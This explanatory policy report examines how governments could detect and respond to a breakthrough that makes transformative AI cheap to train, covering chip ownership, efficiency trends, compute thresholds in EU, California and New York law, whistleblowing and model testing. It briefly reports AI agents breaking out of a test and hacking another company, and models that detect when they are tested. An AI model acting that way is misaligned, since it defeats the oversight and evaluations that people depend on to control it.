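# What governments could do if powerful AI suddenly became cheap to train

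## What would a compute-cheap AI breakthrough be?

A compute-cheap AI breakthrough is a hypothetical discovery that would let someone train transformative AI on a small fraction of the chips already installed around the world. "Compute" is the computing power used to train or run an AI system, and "transformative" means able to change the economy or the balance of power as much as the industrial revolution did. No such discovery is publicly known. The possibility concerns governments because most serious plans for controlling advanced AI begin with controlling chips, and assume that a dangerous system needs a great many of them.

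### Training, inference and efficiency

Nearly all leading AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, the network repeatedly makes predictions about a large amount of data, such as the next word in a passage, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. Inference is using the trained network to compute an output from an input, without changing the weights.

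The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP, or arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, that it performs. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Nvidia's H100, the data-centre chip that analysts use as a unit for comparing others ("H100-equivalents"), performs very roughly 10^15 operations a second at its peak. Ten thousand H100s at that speed would reach GPT-4's total in about 23 days, though real runs fall well short of peak speed. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) distinguishes this total from the capacity of the machine that does the work, because some research needs few operations but still needs a large machine. A new training method could likewise reduce one without reducing the other.

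Developers can get a better model by using more compute or by using it more efficiently. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a method yields per unit of compute. The best-known gain in algorithmic efficiency is the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that the Transformer's inventors worked with about as much data and compute as researchers already had.

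Spending has nonetheless driven much of the progress. Researchers have found "scaling laws", which describe how a model's prediction errors fall predictably as compute, data and model size grow, and developers have scaled up accordingly. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable systems grew by a factor of 350 million over 13 years, doubling about every six months. The number of operations a dollar buys doubled only every two years or more, so most of the growth came from buying more chips.

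### Why governments reached for the chips

AI has three technical inputs (data, algorithms and compute), plus the skilled people who combine them. A government could try to control any of these. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the easiest to govern because of four properties.

Compute is detectable because a large training run occupies thousands of chips in a data centre that can cover several football fields. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Developers could hide some sites underground or inside other industrial plants, but that costs money.

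Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can refuse access to it or unplug it. A chip that is busy with one job also cannot do another. A published algorithm has neither feature, since anyone can copy it at almost no cost. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.

Compute is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips and look up their speed and memory. No comparable measure exists for the talent of a research team.

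Few firms make the hardware used for advanced AI. In 2020 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC held about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print them, and Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs, the processors used for most AI work.

Sastry and colleagues rate the other inputs, and the finished model, on the same scale:

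| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Finished model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

These properties led to compute governance, the practice of steering AI by tracking, allocating or restricting chips and their use. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, and both American and European rules have applied extra scrutiny to models trained with more than a set amount of compute.

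Sastry and colleagues, who make the case for governing AI through chips, concede that their focus on deep learning, an unusually compute-intensive branch of AI, biases them towards finding compute important. They also recommend exempting small-scale computing from regulation to protect privacy. That is sensible while dangerous systems need huge clusters, but after a compute-cheap breakthrough, the exempt machines could train such systems. Governments would then have to rely on the controls in the table's rows for algorithms and talent.

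### How it differs from steady progress

Algorithms improve every year, several-fold by most estimates, so governments already face a continuing fall in the compute needed for any fixed level of ability. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) distinguishes two consequences. The "access effect" is that more actors can afford a given level of performance, and the "performance effect" is that every actor gets more from its existing budget. Together, these effects mean that the largest investor reaches a new capability first, and a developer with a moderate budget reaches it later, by which point the largest investor has moved on to higher performance.

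Heim, Anderljung and colleagues conclude in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* that as long as extra scale keeps improving models, a small number of actors will build the most capable ones, and governments can influence those actors through the chips they use. But governments lose control over older levels of capability. Whether that is tolerable depends on whether the danger comes from having more capable models than others or from models reaching some absolute level of capability.

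Some slower routes are less comfortable. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) models a world in which returns to compute diminish, so very large models lose their advantage over modest ones until frontier ability is available almost everywhere. Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, or run a finished model for longer on each problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists both among the ways that training size stops being a good guide to risk. Distributed training, which spreads one run over many smaller sites, is a different problem because it makes the compute harder to see without making the total small. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) proposes countermeasures, such as chip tracking and forensic accounting, that still depend on there being a lot of hardware to find.

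A compute-cheap breakthrough would remove the need for a large cluster in one step. Developers could use chips already in place, so nobody would have to order hardware or build a data centre, and regulators would lose the warning that such purchases give. The first to build powerful AI would be the people who know the method, rather than those with the biggest budgets, who would get there first in the steady case. Large stocks of chips might still be a major advantage if the new method also improves with scale, which the definition leaves open.

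It also doesn't specify how small a "small fraction" is. In *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) describes a spectrum from ordinary algorithmic progress to an entirely new paradigm. He considers a new paradigm more speculative, and almost impossible to reverse once it has arrived. He thinks governing AI through compute would probably be infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. A method that needed a thousand H100s would also be a compute-cheap breakthrough, but it would leave governments with considerably more options.

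Narrow AI systems have already performed very well with little training compute. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, beat human performance after training with fewer than 10^23 operations, about a hundredth of GPT-4's total according to Heim and colleagues. A compute-cheap breakthrough would make it possible to train highly capable general AI with similarly little compute.

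### "Brain in a box in a basement"

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI modelled on the brain, gives the fullest account of the extreme case. *Foom & Doom 1: "Brain in a box in a basement"* (Byrnes, 2025) defends an old scenario, associated with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a small team with very little compute takes a system from unimpressive to superhuman in a short time.

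Byrnes argues that there is a fairly simple and much more efficient way of learning that nobody yet understands but somebody eventually will. Groups of humans can found companies and build them up to a billion dollars in yearly revenue with no outside help, and he believes large language models will never manage this, however far developers scale them. Human brains can do it even though their design has to fit in a genome of about 25,000 genes, which must also specify the rest of the body. He thinks the cortex, the brain's outer layer, is a more or less uniform learning algorithm.

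He bases his numbers on his views about what the brain computes. He guesses that one consumer gaming card could run a human-level system at human speed and could even train it from scratch, which would take about a thousand times less training compute than language models used in 2022. In practice he expects researchers to use something like ten H100s and finish in a couple of weeks. These figures are roughly consistent, since a thousandth of GPT-4's training compute is 2 × 10^22 FLOP, which ten H100s at peak would complete in about 23 days.

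He also supposes that getting from the method's first impressive results to superintelligence would take little work, perhaps zero to 30 person-years, and at most two calendar years. Tens of thousands of actors around the world could then train such a system. Knowing the location of every giant data centre would help governments only slightly.

Byrnes acknowledges that many researchers think this scenario unlikely. He estimates that probably more than 95% of people in AI alignment, safety and governance expect language models to lead smoothly to superintelligence, and he reports that most of his colleagues consider his scenario somewhere between extraordinarily unlikely and already refuted. He also concedes that sudden leaps of this size are rare in technologies that promise inventors large profits. His essay does not defend its hardware estimate, the number that matters most for governments.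 His scenario is best treated as the limiting case. Any method with similar costs would put states in the same position, even if it had nothing to do with brains.

### Three quantities

A government's options after such a breakthrough depend on how much it costs to train a system with the new method, how much it costs to run that system, and how many people know the method.

The amount of compute needed for training determines who can repeat the breakthrough and whether anyone else would notice. If a method needs 5,000 chips, only firms and states can use it, and doing so leaves a physical trace. A university department could use a method that needs ten.

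How much an owner can do with a trained system depends on the cost of running it. One copy of a brilliant model can do the work of one brilliant worker, or a few if it runs fast, but a million copies could do far more. If each copy needed a large cluster, the owners of big data centres would keep a great advantage even if training were cheap. Byrnes expects each copy to need far less, and thinks enough chips already exist to run hundreds of millions of human-level systems.

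At present these two costs lie far apart. Barnett writes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train and then run on a cluster of only a few. Sastry and colleagues, writing in 2024, put a single copy at perhaps a few dozen chips. (Running models still uses more compute in total than training them, because so many people use them at once.)

Plans for restraint depend on that gap. The regime that Barnett examines would ban training runs above a set size and gather large clusters into monitored data centres, while leaving people free to use existing models. It aims to prevent dangerous models from being built, because controlling them afterwards is much harder. The weights of the largest open models take up only about one terabyte, so they are easy to copy, and no one knows how to prove to a rival that every copy has been deleted.

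That reasoning is about compute-heavy AI, and it applies poorly to AI that takes little compute to train. If training a model took little more compute than running it, any machine able to run the model could also train a new one. Guarding the weights would then protect little, because a thief who had the method could train a new set. Inspectors could no longer ignore small machines on the assumption that they only run approved systems. The distinction between training and inference might even lose its meaning. Byrnes expects brain-like systems to keep learning while in use, and Barnett allows that future developments may blur the line.

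Knowledge of the method would then be the scarce input. Barnett observes that few researchers today can meaningfully advance the frontier, which gives a government some hope of identifying them. But a person may know only that such a method is possible, understand the main idea, or have working code, and any of these is easier to pass on than a shipment of chips. Because people can't be made to forget what they have learned, the number who know the method would only grow.

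### Four possible discoverers

How many people know the method at the start, and which government hears of it first, would depend on who finds it.

The breakthrough might come from a government's own programme, such as one at a defence laboratory. Officials would learn of it early, and the people involved would already work under secrecy rules, so the state would have the widest choice of what to do next.

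A domestic company might find it. Large sums are going into the search. The news outlet Transformer reports in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* that some leading figures consider scaling language models a dead end. Yann LeCun said as much before he left Meta. The home government would have legal authority over the company but might learn of the breakthrough late, and the company would have commercial reasons to keep quiet or to sell.

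If a rival state made the discovery, in its own laboratories or through a firm it controlled, other governments would have no legal authority over the developer and might depend on intelligence services to learn about the breakthrough.

The last case is open publication. An academic group or a few independent researchers might post a paper and code, perhaps without seeing how important the result is. This is less likely if finding the method takes a lot of compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* notes that researchers need compute to test new algorithms, which would favour large firms and states. Byrnes, however, thinks the decisive work is being done now by people who experiment with toy models and publish what they find. If the method were published openly, every government would learn of it when everyone else did. Lead time, the interval between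 one actor obtaining the breakthrough and others obtaining it, would shrink to however long competent readers took to make it work.

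## How cheap could training become, and who could then do it?

Who could use a breakthrough of a given size depends on how much compute it would take to train transformative AI with today's methods. Nobody knows that figure, so we assume 10^26 FLOP, about five times the estimate for GPT-4. The chip counts that follow would rise or fall in proportion to this figure.

### From 32,000 chips to one

Chips spend much of a real training run waiting for data, so a reasonable estimate for an H100 is 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, or 40% of its peak. Meta reported using about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, and *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) puts the run at 30.84 million H100-hours. That works out to 3.4 × 10^14 FLOP per second per chip, so the estimate is slightly high, and the true chip counts could be almost a fifth higher than those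 calculated from it.

At the working figure, 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours, or 32,000 H100s running for 90 days. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) cites reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, while its capacity grew from about 400,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents. This implies a rental price of slightly under $2 per chip-hour. Prices have since risen by about 30%, which is a small change compared with savings of this size.

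| Saving | Size of run | Hardware needed | Rent at $2 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 H100s for 90 days | $140 million |
| 100-fold | 10^24 FLOP | 320 H100s for 90 days | $1.4 million |
| 1,000-fold | 10^23 FLOP | 32 H100s for 90 days | $140,000 |
| 1,000,000-fold | 10^20 FLOP | 1 H100 for about 3 days | $140 |

All this assumes the method runs well on ordinary AI chips. Small owners still could not use a method that needed an unusual amount of memory, or very fast links between thousands of chips, even if its total FLOP were low.

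### Who owns that much hardware

By the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents of AI chips, on Epoch AI's estimate, and 12 to 16 million of those were running. The rest were probably awaiting installation. Epoch figures in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, show that the peak capacity of all chips sold grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, which implies a total of about 31 million H100-equivalents by then. H100-equivalents compare chips by peak speed on low-precision arithmetic and ignore memory, which matters for running models. Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips, for example, make up half of the world's peak speed but 73% of its estimated capacity for running models on long, multi-step tasks.

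Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies owned just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and capacity they rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes both and estimates a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, though ChinaTalk claims accuracy only to within a factor of ten.

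Without any saving, a 32,000-chip run is a project for a large company or a state. The whole operating stock is enough for only 375 to 500 clusters of that size. The leading developers could each spare one easily. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for the end of 2025 ranging from about 600,000 H100-equivalents at SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, to 1.7 million at OpenAI. A single site can hold several such clusters. Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana had about 500,000 H100-equivalents of the chips that Anthropic uses.

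After a thousandfold saving, the same stock of chips would make 375,000 to 500,000 clusters, each large enough for the training run. Thirty-two chips fit in four standard servers and cost about a million dollars. They would draw about as much power as 35 American homes (Scher and Thiergart, 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*). University departments, start-ups, well-funded criminal groups and almost every government could obtain that many. Concentrated ownership would offer less protection than it seems to, because owners outside the five American giants and China hold nearly a quarter of the chips, or almost 5 million H100-equivalents. The giants also rent out their chips, so a customer who owns none could do the run for the price of a flat.

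At a millionfold saving, it hardly matters who owns data-centre chips. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, has about a twelfth of an H100's peak speed at the precision commonly used for training, so at the same 40% efficiency it would finish the run in about five weeks. Before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, manufacturers were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026). Many of those are far weaker than an RTX 4090, but if even a small fraction were powerful enough, millions of households could use the method.

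### The savings that arrive every year

Training will become somewhat cheaper even without a breakthrough. The best-known estimate comes from Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, who compared hundreds of language models and found that the compute needed for a given level of performance fell about 2.8-fold a year between 2012 and 2023, or 22,000-fold in all. Scher and Thiergart illustrate this trend with a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 and would take about 1,000 in 2024. Hardware is also improving, so a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computation each year.

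Other estimates range from about twofold to 60-fold a year, largely because they measure different things. Ho's group looked at how well models predict text. The highest estimates measure how fast the compute needed to match an earlier model's test scores falls, and test scores also improve with better data, extra training after the main run, and longer reasoning before the model answers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in the compute of the main training run, though reasoning models cost more to run. Developers trying to match an existing model can also train on its outputs, which its original developer could not do.

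Estimates of efficiency gains also depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with mixture-of-experts models, Transformers that use only part of the network for each word. Compared with the LSTM, the network design that the Transformer displaced, these models appear to become about 63% more efficient each year as developers use more compute. But their advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays constant at twofold. Gundlach and colleagues' own reconstruction of progress from 2012 to 2023 gives a rate of about 2.1-fold a year.

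If savings grow 2.1-fold a year, they reach a thousandfold in a little over nine years. That takes just over six years at threefold and about 20 months at 60-fold. A millionfold saving takes twice as long at each rate. Ordinary progress may therefore bring a thousandfold saving within a decade, but after a sudden breakthrough governments would have to respond without those years to prepare.

### Could someone find a large saving with few chips?

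In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett listed 36 improvements to the main training stage used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and the Chinese DeepSeek-V3, and added up the computation in the experiments of the paper that introduced each one. About half would have been possible with no more than eight H100s, and about half with no more total compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 model. The experiments in the Transformer paper used 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on eight chips that together had less than a tenth of the speed of one H100. At the working figure, a single H100 could repeat them in about 28 hours.

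These figures cover only successful, published experiments. They leave out failed attempts, the earlier research each paper built on, later tests at large scale, and unpublished discoveries at closed companies. On the other hand, researchers with less compute would probably have used it more carefully. Barnett also found that the total number of operations required is growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take around 1,000 H100s and 10^24 FLOP, ten times the compute of the whole training run in the thousandfold case.

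Gundlach and colleagues ran their own experiments and concluded that the gains would be less widely shared. They removed improvements one at a time from a small modern Transformer and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same prediction error. Together, the improvements they tested, including the switch from LSTMs, cut compute 7.9-fold, well below the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the individual savings. Including other researchers' estimates for better data and similar changes brought the total at small scale to about 76-fold, far below 22,000-fold.

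Most of the missing gain seems to come from improvements that save more as runs get bigger. Suppose an old method needs compute C to reach some level of error and a new one needs only C/f(C). If both methods' errors fall as a power of compute, with exponent α for the old method and a larger β for the new one, then the saving, f(C), grows in proportion to C^(1 − α/β). Gundlach and colleagues found this pattern when they compared LSTMs with Transformers. The Transformer's advantage was 7.9-fold at an easy target, 29-fold at a harder one and about 77-fold at the scale of 2017's models. Extrapolated to 2023, the saving was 352-fold from switching to an early form of Transformer and 3,360-fold from all improvements together.

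That last step is a large extrapolation, because their largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, while leading models have hundreds of billions. They did not test choices of training data or methods from after 2023, and they warn that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. Still, Josephson, who works at the University of Chicago's XLab, found a similar split with a different model. His team tested improvements on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and got a combined 3.5-fold saving from three that work at any size. Published results for improvements that depend on scale, chiefly the Transformer, showed gains of 10- to 50-fold. His team did not test several model sizes, so it sorted methods into the two groups partly by reading the literature.

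DeepSeek-V3 combined such improvements, and its final training run took 2.8 million hours on H800s, a weaker chip than the H100, against Llama's 30.84 million H100-hours. That is still about 1,300 chips running for 90 days, and Josephson notes that the most important of DeepSeek's techniques work best at scale. He infers that restricting hardware would slow the discovery of major advances. Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI could improve itself, has objected that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress has continued even though few organisations do the very largest runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s.

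Both findings can be true. The Transformer's inventors needed very little compute to find it, but learning how good it was took much more. A breakthrough that greatly cut the compute needed for training would be easier to confirm than the Transformer was, because the finished model would be the proof. If 10^23 FLOP now produced what used to take 10^26, the inventor would need 32 chips to demonstrate it, or perhaps 3,200 if it took a hundred full-sized attempts. Noticing the breakthrough would be harder than confirming it, since a method whose advantage grows with scale may look ordinary in the smaller tests before the full run. However, all of these studies concern refinements to language models, so they provide little evidence about how much compute it would take to find an approach that isn't a language model.

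### What the brain suggests

The human brain is the only working example of general intelligence, and it learns from far less experience than a language model does. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Joseph Carlsmith judged that 10^15 FLOP per second was more likely than not enough to do what a brain does, given the right software. The methods he compared mostly gave estimates between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP per second.

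Thirty years, the time a person takes to become an experienced adult, is about 10^9 seconds. A computer running at the middle figure would perform about 10^24 FLOP in that time, which is the hundredfold saving in the table. The low figure gives 10^22 FLOP, or three H100s for 90 days, and the high figure gives 10^26, which is no saving. Byrnes's guess of a thousandth of GPT-4's compute is equivalent to a brain running at about 2 × 10^13 FLOP per second, near the bottom of Carlsmith's range.

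So the brain gives some reason to take savings of a hundredfold or even several thousandfold seriously, but little reason to expect a millionfold saving. A designed algorithm might learn more efficiently than the one evolution produced, so the brain estimate isn't a strict lower limit. The estimate could also be too low, because people inherit the results of hundreds of millions of years of evolution, and a machine might have to repeat some of that evolutionary search during training. Byrnes thinks the genome is too small to carry much of that inheritance.

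### Who would gain most

Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguish between the access and performance effects of gradual progress, and both would follow from a sudden thousandfold gain in training efficiency. The access effect is that someone with 32 chips could build what used to take 32,000. The performance effect is that OpenAI, with about 54,000 times as many chips as that person, would also become a thousand times more effective. If it used its entire end-2025 fleet for one 90-day run, it could do the equivalent of 5 × 10^30 FLOP by the old methods. It could also run vastly more copies of the resulting model than someone with 32 chips could.

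Whether the extra compute would give a decisive lead depends on how much it improves the model. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* uses a standard scaling law in which the part of a model's prediction error that training can remove is proportional to C^(−0.155), where C is compute. The paper compares a developer who always spends $1,000, enough for about 10^20 FLOP, with a leader whose spending grows about 3.6-fold a year. Both benefit from the same better chips and algorithms. The gap between their errors widens for a little over three years and then shrinks, because the leader's extra spending brings ever smaller improvements. Under an older scaling law, the gap peaks after about ten years.

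The same formula implies that if everyone's compute suddenly became a thousand times more effective, the gap in error between any two developers would shrink to about a third of its size. A millionfold gain would shrink it to less than an eighth. On this view, a breakthrough would give developers with little compute powerful systems and also bring them closer to those with the most.

There are good reasons to doubt that errors in predicting text are the right thing to compare. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson point out that the largest developers would keep their lead longer on tasks that require many correct steps in a row. They are also unsure whether the model holds for systems that learn by trial and error or from data they generate themselves, since these systems aren't limited to imitating human text. Their evidence is mixed. The best models that are cheap to run had been catching up with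 the best models overall, but the gap looked constant or possibly widening among open models, where parameter counts give a rough idea of training compute.

*Meek Models* assumes that the $1,000 developer gets the full 2.8-fold yearly gain in algorithms, but Gundlach's later experiments on the origin of algorithmic progress suggest that small runs gained less than 100-fold over eleven years, or about 1.5-fold a year at most. Large developers gained much more. If a breakthrough follows that pattern, the owners of the largest clusters would benefit most and might keep a long lead, even while thousands of smaller groups became able to train systems as capable as the ones that governments worry about now.

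## How would governments learn that it had happened?

If a breakthrough sharply cut the compute needed to train powerful AI, a government would probably learn of it from someone who knew about it or from a released model, because the training run itself would be too small to notice. If the compute needed fell a thousandfold, so that training took only 32 chips, a customer renting them would look like any other. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) calls research on fewer than about eight H100s effectively undetectable and knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters.

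### What each discoverer would give away

If a government laboratory made the discovery, its managers would know as soon as the results came in, but the rest of the government might not find out for some time. Harry Truman was vice-president while the Manhattan Project was building the atomic bomb, and he got his first full briefing on it nearly two weeks after he became president. Other governments would have to rely on spies, or on side effects such as well-known researchers leaving their posts.

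If a company made the discovery, the staff who ran the experiments would know first, then their managers. Officials could learn of it from the company, from an employee, or from the sale of a model that nobody else could have made so cheaply. A low price alone is weak evidence, because companies also sell at a loss to win customers.

Intelligence services would have to find a rival state's discovery. They could use informants and intercepted messages, which have uncovered secret weapons programmes, and check financial records for chip rentals and hiring. Scher expects AI research to be harder to find than those programmes were, because only its chips and data centres have a notable physical footprint, and research needs few of them. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, adds that Chinese laboratories are probably harder to infiltrate than Western ones.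 But leading Chinese firms increasingly release their models openly, so foreign governments can at least study the finished models.

An openly published method would reach specialists first, and officials would depend on one of them to recognise its importance. That could take months if the method's advantage only appears in large training runs. Scher suggests copying the International Atomic Energy Agency, which systematically collects and analyses scientific papers as part of its nuclear inspections.

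### Legal thresholds are too high

Several governments already require AI developers to report on their models, and mostly use the size of the training run to decide which models the rules cover.

| Law | Run that triggers the main duties | Status in November 2026 | Deadline for reporting a serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | "Without undue delay" |
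| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP | In force since January 2026 | 15 days after discovery |
| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10^26 FLOP | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened |

California's figures come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), and New York's from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley. Both states impose extra duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and both require a warning within 24 hours if an incident puts lives at imminent risk. Illinois has passed a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The US federal government also had a threshold of 10^26 FLOP from October 2023 until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

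A hundredfold reduction from the working figure of 10^26 FLOP would put the run below all of these thresholds. A thousandfold reduction would bring it to 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of the European threshold and a thousandth of the American ones. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines use 10^23 FLOP as a rough test of whether a model counts as general-purpose, so a developer might argue that the Act's rules for such models did not apply.

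California counts the compute of the original run together with any later fine-tuning, so an existing giant model improved by a cheap method might still exceed the limit, but a model trained cheaply from scratch would not.

Under the EU law, the Commission can also apply the stricter rules to a smaller model if its capabilities match those of the largest ones. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to such models. But somebody has to notice the model first, and the rules are aimed at models that companies put on the European market. They might not cover a system that its owner kept for private use.

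*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues) argues for using a threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, and for updating it, partly because better algorithms can undercut it. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend changes to the legal definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The legislature also acknowledged that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law. But a yearly review is too slow for a sudden discovery, and a threshold low enough to catch a 32-chip run would cover a very large number of harmless projects.

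### Duties that need not depend on size

Barnett recommends that governments protect whistleblowers, consider independent audits and resident inspectors, and require developers to report capabilities and incidents. He warns that without this information, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. None of these measures requires a compute threshold, but current laws usually include one.

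California requires incident reports only for models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. For smaller general-purpose models, reports are "encouraged, but not required." The definition of an incident is also narrow, covering deaths and injuries from stolen model weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophe, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, the state said the attack did not meet the reporting threshold. A scientific discovery that has harmed nobody fits this definition even less.

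Governor Newsom responded by asking state agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). On 18 November, California published its recommendations for legislation, which include continuing oversight of developers and plans for emergencies (summarised in Varona, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, 2026). Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also say that the state needs to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents (*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out California's law, 2026). Even a much broader duty to report incidents would reveal a breakthrough only after something had gone wrong.

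A duty to report capabilities would give governments earlier warning. A developer would have to tell the government when a model passed a set level of ability, or reached a known level with far less compute than before, whatever the size of the training run. None of the laws in the table requires a company to report that it has found a cheaper way to train. California requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months, but only for models above the threshold. The state's emergency office may pass incident reports to the federal government but does not have to, and it must first weigh the risk to trade secrets.

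Whistleblower law comes closest to covering models of any size. California's employment rules protect disclosures about any general-purpose model, even a small one, if the employer has trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. The rules would therefore protect an OpenAI safety employee who told the state's attorney general or a federal authority about a dangerous model trained on 32 chips, but not an employee of a start-up that had trained only small models.

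At large companies, California's special whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. A researcher who discovered a cheap training method probably wouldn't qualify. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes this limit to late amendments. Other employees keep their general right to report lawbreaking, but discovering an efficient algorithm isn't illegal. New York dropped whistleblower protection from its final act and exempted academic research, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

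Paying informants might do more than protecting them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives people who report financial crimes 10–30% of the money it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher proposes similar rewards for exposing secret AI projects, along with asylum for informants and their families. His proposal assumes a treaty that bans some AI research, so informants would have a violation to report. Without a ban, a government would have to pay for news of a lawful discovery, with no fine to fund the reward.

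Evaluators working inside a company could see an unusual result before it led to an incident or a product. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. California has not done this for AI. Its two auditing laws, passed in September 2026, regulate who may audit AI systems but don't require anyone to get an audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. The governor's order that month raised the possibility of placing approved auditors on site at the leading companies. On-site auditors would help if one of those companies made the discovery, but governments can't put inspectors in every university department and start-up.

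### Testing models for an unexplained jump

A government that can't see the training may still be able to test the finished model. Evaluators would measure the model's abilities on a wide set of tasks, find out how much compute its developer had used, and check whether it fit the trend for other models. If it performed far better than its compute predicted, the government would need to find out why.

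Algorithms improve anyway, so a large jump would be easier to detect than a small one. Barnett cites estimates that ordinary progress cuts the compute needed for a given ability by between threefold and 60-fold a year, or between 1.7-fold and 7.7-fold over six months. A tenfold saving would therefore be hard to distinguish from six months of fast ordinary progress, but a thousandfold saving would stand out, because ordinary progress would take well over a year to match it even at the 60-fold rate.

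Evaluators would then have to rule out more ordinary explanations. The developer might have trained the model on the outputs of a larger one, included the test questions in its training data, let it reason for longer before answering, or understated the compute used in training. Evaluators could check some of this by writing new questions, fixing how long the model may run, and asking for the training records.

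Scher lists such tests among his ways of checking a research ban. Under a ban, any rise in ability would be suspicious because both compute and research would be restricted. Without one, abilities rise every few months, so evaluators would find it much harder to tell an unusual rise from ordinary progress. He also notes that researchers can't yet reliably predict how changes in compute, data and algorithms will affect what a model can do, and that some models detect when they are being tested. He concludes that a surprising score can justify an investigation but can't establish what happened.

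Testing cannot detect a secret model, because evaluators need access to it. A company could also hide the breakthrough by using the new method to train a model no better than its competitors' and keeping the cost secret. Its test scores would fit the trend, so only someone who knew the true size of the training run would notice anything odd. Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective ways to detect projects that are secret from the start.

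### How governments found out before

In early 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, looked through foreign journals for responses to his work on nuclear fission. He found that papers on the subject had almost disappeared and that the leading American physicists had stopped publishing on it. He concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin in April (David Holloway, *Stalin and the Bomb*, 1994). Flyorov was right, though Soviet spies had already obtained British papers on the bomb the previous autumn.

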